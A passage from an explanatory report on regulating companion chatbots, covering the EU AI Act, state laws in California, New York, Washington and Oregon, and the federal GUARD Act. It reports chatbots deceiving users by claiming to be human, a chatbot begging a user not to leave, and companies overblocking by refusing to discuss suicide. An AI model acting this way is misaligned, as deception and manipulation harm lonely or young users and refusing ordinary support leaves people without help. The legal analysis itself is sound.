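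One notice may achieve little if the chatbot contradicts it. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, describes asking several companion chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. One character on Character.AI said she was and asked why Phillips wanted to know. Another, based on Oscar Wilde, replied "I am quite human, I assure you". A chatbot on the service Nastia admitted it was not quite human but said it felt very much alive.

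Character.AI could argue that no user believes they are talking to the real Oscar Wilde, and that it discloses elsewhere on the screen that its characters are not real people. The argument is weaker for an invented girlfriend with an ordinary name. A more basic problem with disclosure is that people can become attached to something they know is a machine. The man in the earlier example might have known all along that he was talking to software.

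Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also prohibits systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour with the same result. Both prohibitions apply whether the distortion is the system's objective or its effect, and recital 29 includes harm that accumulates over time. A regulator could therefore consider a user's whole relationship with a chatbot without having to find that any single message was illegal.

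A claim that a companion had broken Article 5 would still be difficult. For the first prohibition, the regulator would have to identify a manipulative technique, and warmth alone is probably not enough. A chatbot that begs a user not to leave is a better candidate, but the provider may reply that the behaviour came from training and nobody designed it. The regulator would also need evidence that the technique distorted the user's decisions. Finally, another ten minutes online is not significant harm, though giving up work or medication might be. The second prohibition seems well suited to cases involving children, but its list of vulnerabilities does not include loneliness, which might have to count as a social situation.

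A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For Article 50 the maximum is €15 million or 3 percent. Users don't receive this money, but a breach could help them in an EU product liability claim by creating a presumption that the chatbot was defective.

Policy discussion about companion chatbots is at an earlier stage. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026) draws on a February 2026 roundtable about whose values shape AI companionship and how the EU might regulate it.

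### American laws on companion chatbots

Several US states define companion chatbots in law and place duties on whoever offers them. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains that Washington's and Oregon's laws apply to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users in the state or controls their access to one. A court therefore doesn't have to decide whether the user, the model's maker or the provider wrote a reply.

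California's SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) says the law covers AI systems that provide "adaptive, human-like responses", can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. The law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. It also excludes some video game characters that can talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants that do not sustain relationships.

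The operator must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. The operator must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including a referral to crisis services, and must publish details of the protocol. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual damages and $1,000 per violation.

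The Future of Privacy Forum calls California's law the most limited and disclosure-focused of the three West Coast laws. The suicide protocol is its most useful part, because operators must have one whether or not any chatbot reply is illegal. But the law has no general rule against making users dependent, so the lonely man's companion chatbot could comply.

New York's law on companion chatbots has been in force since 5 November 2025. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier interactions to personalise new ones, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes customer service systems and those primarily designed and marketed for efficiency, research or technical assistance.

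According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), the law requires operators to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, refer users to crisis services, and disclose that the user is not talking to a human. They must repeat this disclosure at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, for adults as well as children. The state's attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Users cannot sue for damages under this law, so a family would have to rely on negligence or product liability, as in *Garcia* and the suits against OpenAI.

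Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in March 2026. Both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington's definition resembles California's. Oregon's covers systems that simulate a sustained platonic, intimate or romantic relationship, and has more exclusions.

These laws come closer to regulating the relationship between chatbot and user. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* reports that Oregon requires operators to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors. Washington requires hourly reminders for minors and protocols that cover eating disorders as well as suicide. It also restricts manipulative ways of keeping people engaged. Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* warns operators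 that borderline techniques become riskier when a companion repeats them over sustained interactions. Rules about individual messages miss this kind of gradual harm.

The two states also require operators to take reasonable steps to stop the AI from making misleading statements about its nature, according to Mondaq's *Pacific Northwest Leads on AI Companion Regulation*. A notice at the edge of the screen may therefore not be enough if the character keeps insisting it is a person.

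In Oregon, people harmed by a violation can seek $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater. Washington treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive act under its Consumer Protection Act, which lets a court award up to three times the actual damages, but the increase can add no more than $25,000. Private claims under that Act normally require an injury to "business or property", so a family might recover subscription fees but probably not damages for a death.

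### The GUARD Act

The federal GUARD Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would go further than the state laws by banning companion chatbots for minors. As introduced, the bill defined an AI companion as a chatbot that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapeutic communication. It also defined a broader category, AI chatbots, which excluded systems that can discuss only a narrow subject.

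Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reports that the GUARD Act would require all chatbots, not just companions, to verify users' ages and disclose that they are not human and not licensed professionals. *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office, says companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urged them to harm themselves or others.

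Covington (2026) notes that the bill's prohibition on making certain chatbots available applies to companies that act knowingly or with reckless disregard. This requirement is a clear improvement on the offences Kidron proposed in the UK, which could have applied to a careful company. It would also make prosecutions harder, because general knowledge that a model sometimes misbehaves may not amount to recklessness about a particular danger.

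The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. It was still awaiting a full Senate vote at the end of June, and no vote appears to have followed. Like the AI LEAD Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### A general assistant used as a companion

Suppose a woman starts using a general assistant for work emails and after a few months talks to it every night about her divorce. Its replies are warm and draw on what she has told it before. Whether a law on companion chatbots protects her depends mainly on how it defines them.

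| Law | What coverage depends on | Would it cover her assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| California | What the chatbot is capable of | Probably |
| Washington | What the chatbot is capable of | Probably |
| New York | Its design and behaviour, with an exclusion based on design and marketing | Doubtful |
| Oregon | Whether it simulates a sustained relationship | Uncertain |
| GUARD Act, as introduced | Its design | Uncertain |

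Under California's law, the assistant seems capable of meeting her social needs, because it already does. The exclusion for productivity tools doesn't help the provider much, since it covers bots used *only* for such purposes. A provider could argue that the law must require more than fluent, friendly conversation, because otherwise almost every modern chatbot would be a companion, but the wording may well have that result. IAPP's *A view from DC* warns that a company using a chatbot to build brand loyalty could easily fall within Washington's similar definition, and MultiState notes that the line between a companion and a customer service bot is unclear in both Washington and Oregon.

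New York's definition gives the provider more ways to avoid coverage. An assistant that answers personal questions but never asks emotional ones unprompted lacks one of the required behaviours. The provider can also point to advertisements about spreadsheets and code to show that it primarily designed and marketed the assistant for efficiency. These criteria make the law easier for companies to apply, but they also let a provider use its marketing to influence whether it is covered. A companion app and a general assistant could have the same conversation with the same woman, and only the companion app's provider would have to check for signs of suicidal thoughts.

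None of these laws depends on how a particular person uses the chatbot. This is understandable because a company needs to know its duties before a conversation starts, and a test based on each user's behaviour would require it to study everyone's conversations. Overall patterns of use could still be evidence of what the assistant was designed for. If internal research showed that many users treated it as a friend, and the company then made it more affectionate, a court might conclude that the company had designed it partly for companionship.

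Legislators could avoid much of this difficulty by regulating features instead of categories of chatbot. They could attach duties to memory, unprompted messages and simulated affection wherever these appear. They could also require a protocol for users in crisis in every chatbot that holds open-ended conversations, since people mention suicide to general assistants too. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* recommends starting from a June 2026 standard by the engineering body IEEE on general-purpose AI that imitates empathy. The standard covers assistants and "co-pilots" as well as products sold as companions. The article's author chaired the group that wrote the standard and so has an interest in promoting it, but the approach fits the woman's case better than a test based on marketing.

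### Objections to companion laws

*The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the bill would trample free speech, import the worst features of existing age checks and exclude parents from the decision. The privacy objection to age checks is serious, because adults would also have to prove their age, perhaps with an identity document, even to ask a chatbot for a recipe. People may also be less willing to discuss an illness or a violent partner if the company knows who they are.

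California avoids checking every user's age by applying its duties for minors only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, but this rewards companies for not finding out. A compromise would be to give everyone the basic protections, such as reminders and crisis referrals, and require age checks only for features that children should not have, such as sexual role-play.

Detecting a crisis also raises privacy concerns. A chatbot must process messages to answer them, so automatically referring a user to a helpline gives the system little new information. The intrusion is much greater if the company records that someone is suicidal, lets staff read the conversation or contacts the police. A law can require the referral without requiring any of those steps.

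Companies may also block too much, for the same reason as in *Garcia*: refusing to discuss suicide is safer for them than risking a lawsuit. New York's law reduces the risk of overblocking by requiring a response to signs of danger without requiring the chatbot to stop talking. California's law is less clear, because a provider could read its duty to prevent suicide content as a reason to avoid the subject. To detect overblocking, regulators could check how often a chatbot turns away people who ask for ordinary support.

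Civil liberties groups have criticised the GUARD Act's language as overly broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. A ban on chatbots that simulate friendship would keep teenagers from conversations that are lawful for everyone else and that a court might treat as protected speech. Supporters can cite the Supreme Court's 2025 decision upholding a Texas law that requires age checks for pornography, but that decision rested on the state's power to keep sexual material from children, and a conversation about a bad day at school is not sexual material. Reminders and crisis protocols should be easier to defend, because they leave users free to continue the conversation.

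The last objection is that restrictions would take away useful support. ITIF argues that companions can help minors as therapists, tutors or coaches. Autonomy's *Me, myself and AI* (2025), a study of young people in the UK, is more cautious, citing early research suggesting that companions may relieve loneliness cheaply and comfort people who have nobody else, but also studies that warn of dependency and a distorted understanding of relationships. The same chatbot could have both effects, even on the same user at different times.

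This evidence favours rules on how companion chatbots behave over a complete ban. A chatbot can comfort a teenager without pretending to be in love, and it can suggest talking to a parent while continuing the conversation. A ban might also push some teenagers towards general assistants that the law does not class as companions, where they could have much the same conversation with fewer protections. Supporters of a ban could answer that companies have had time to make companions safe for children but have not. If that continues, a temporary ban for younger children would be easier to justify than one for every user under 18.
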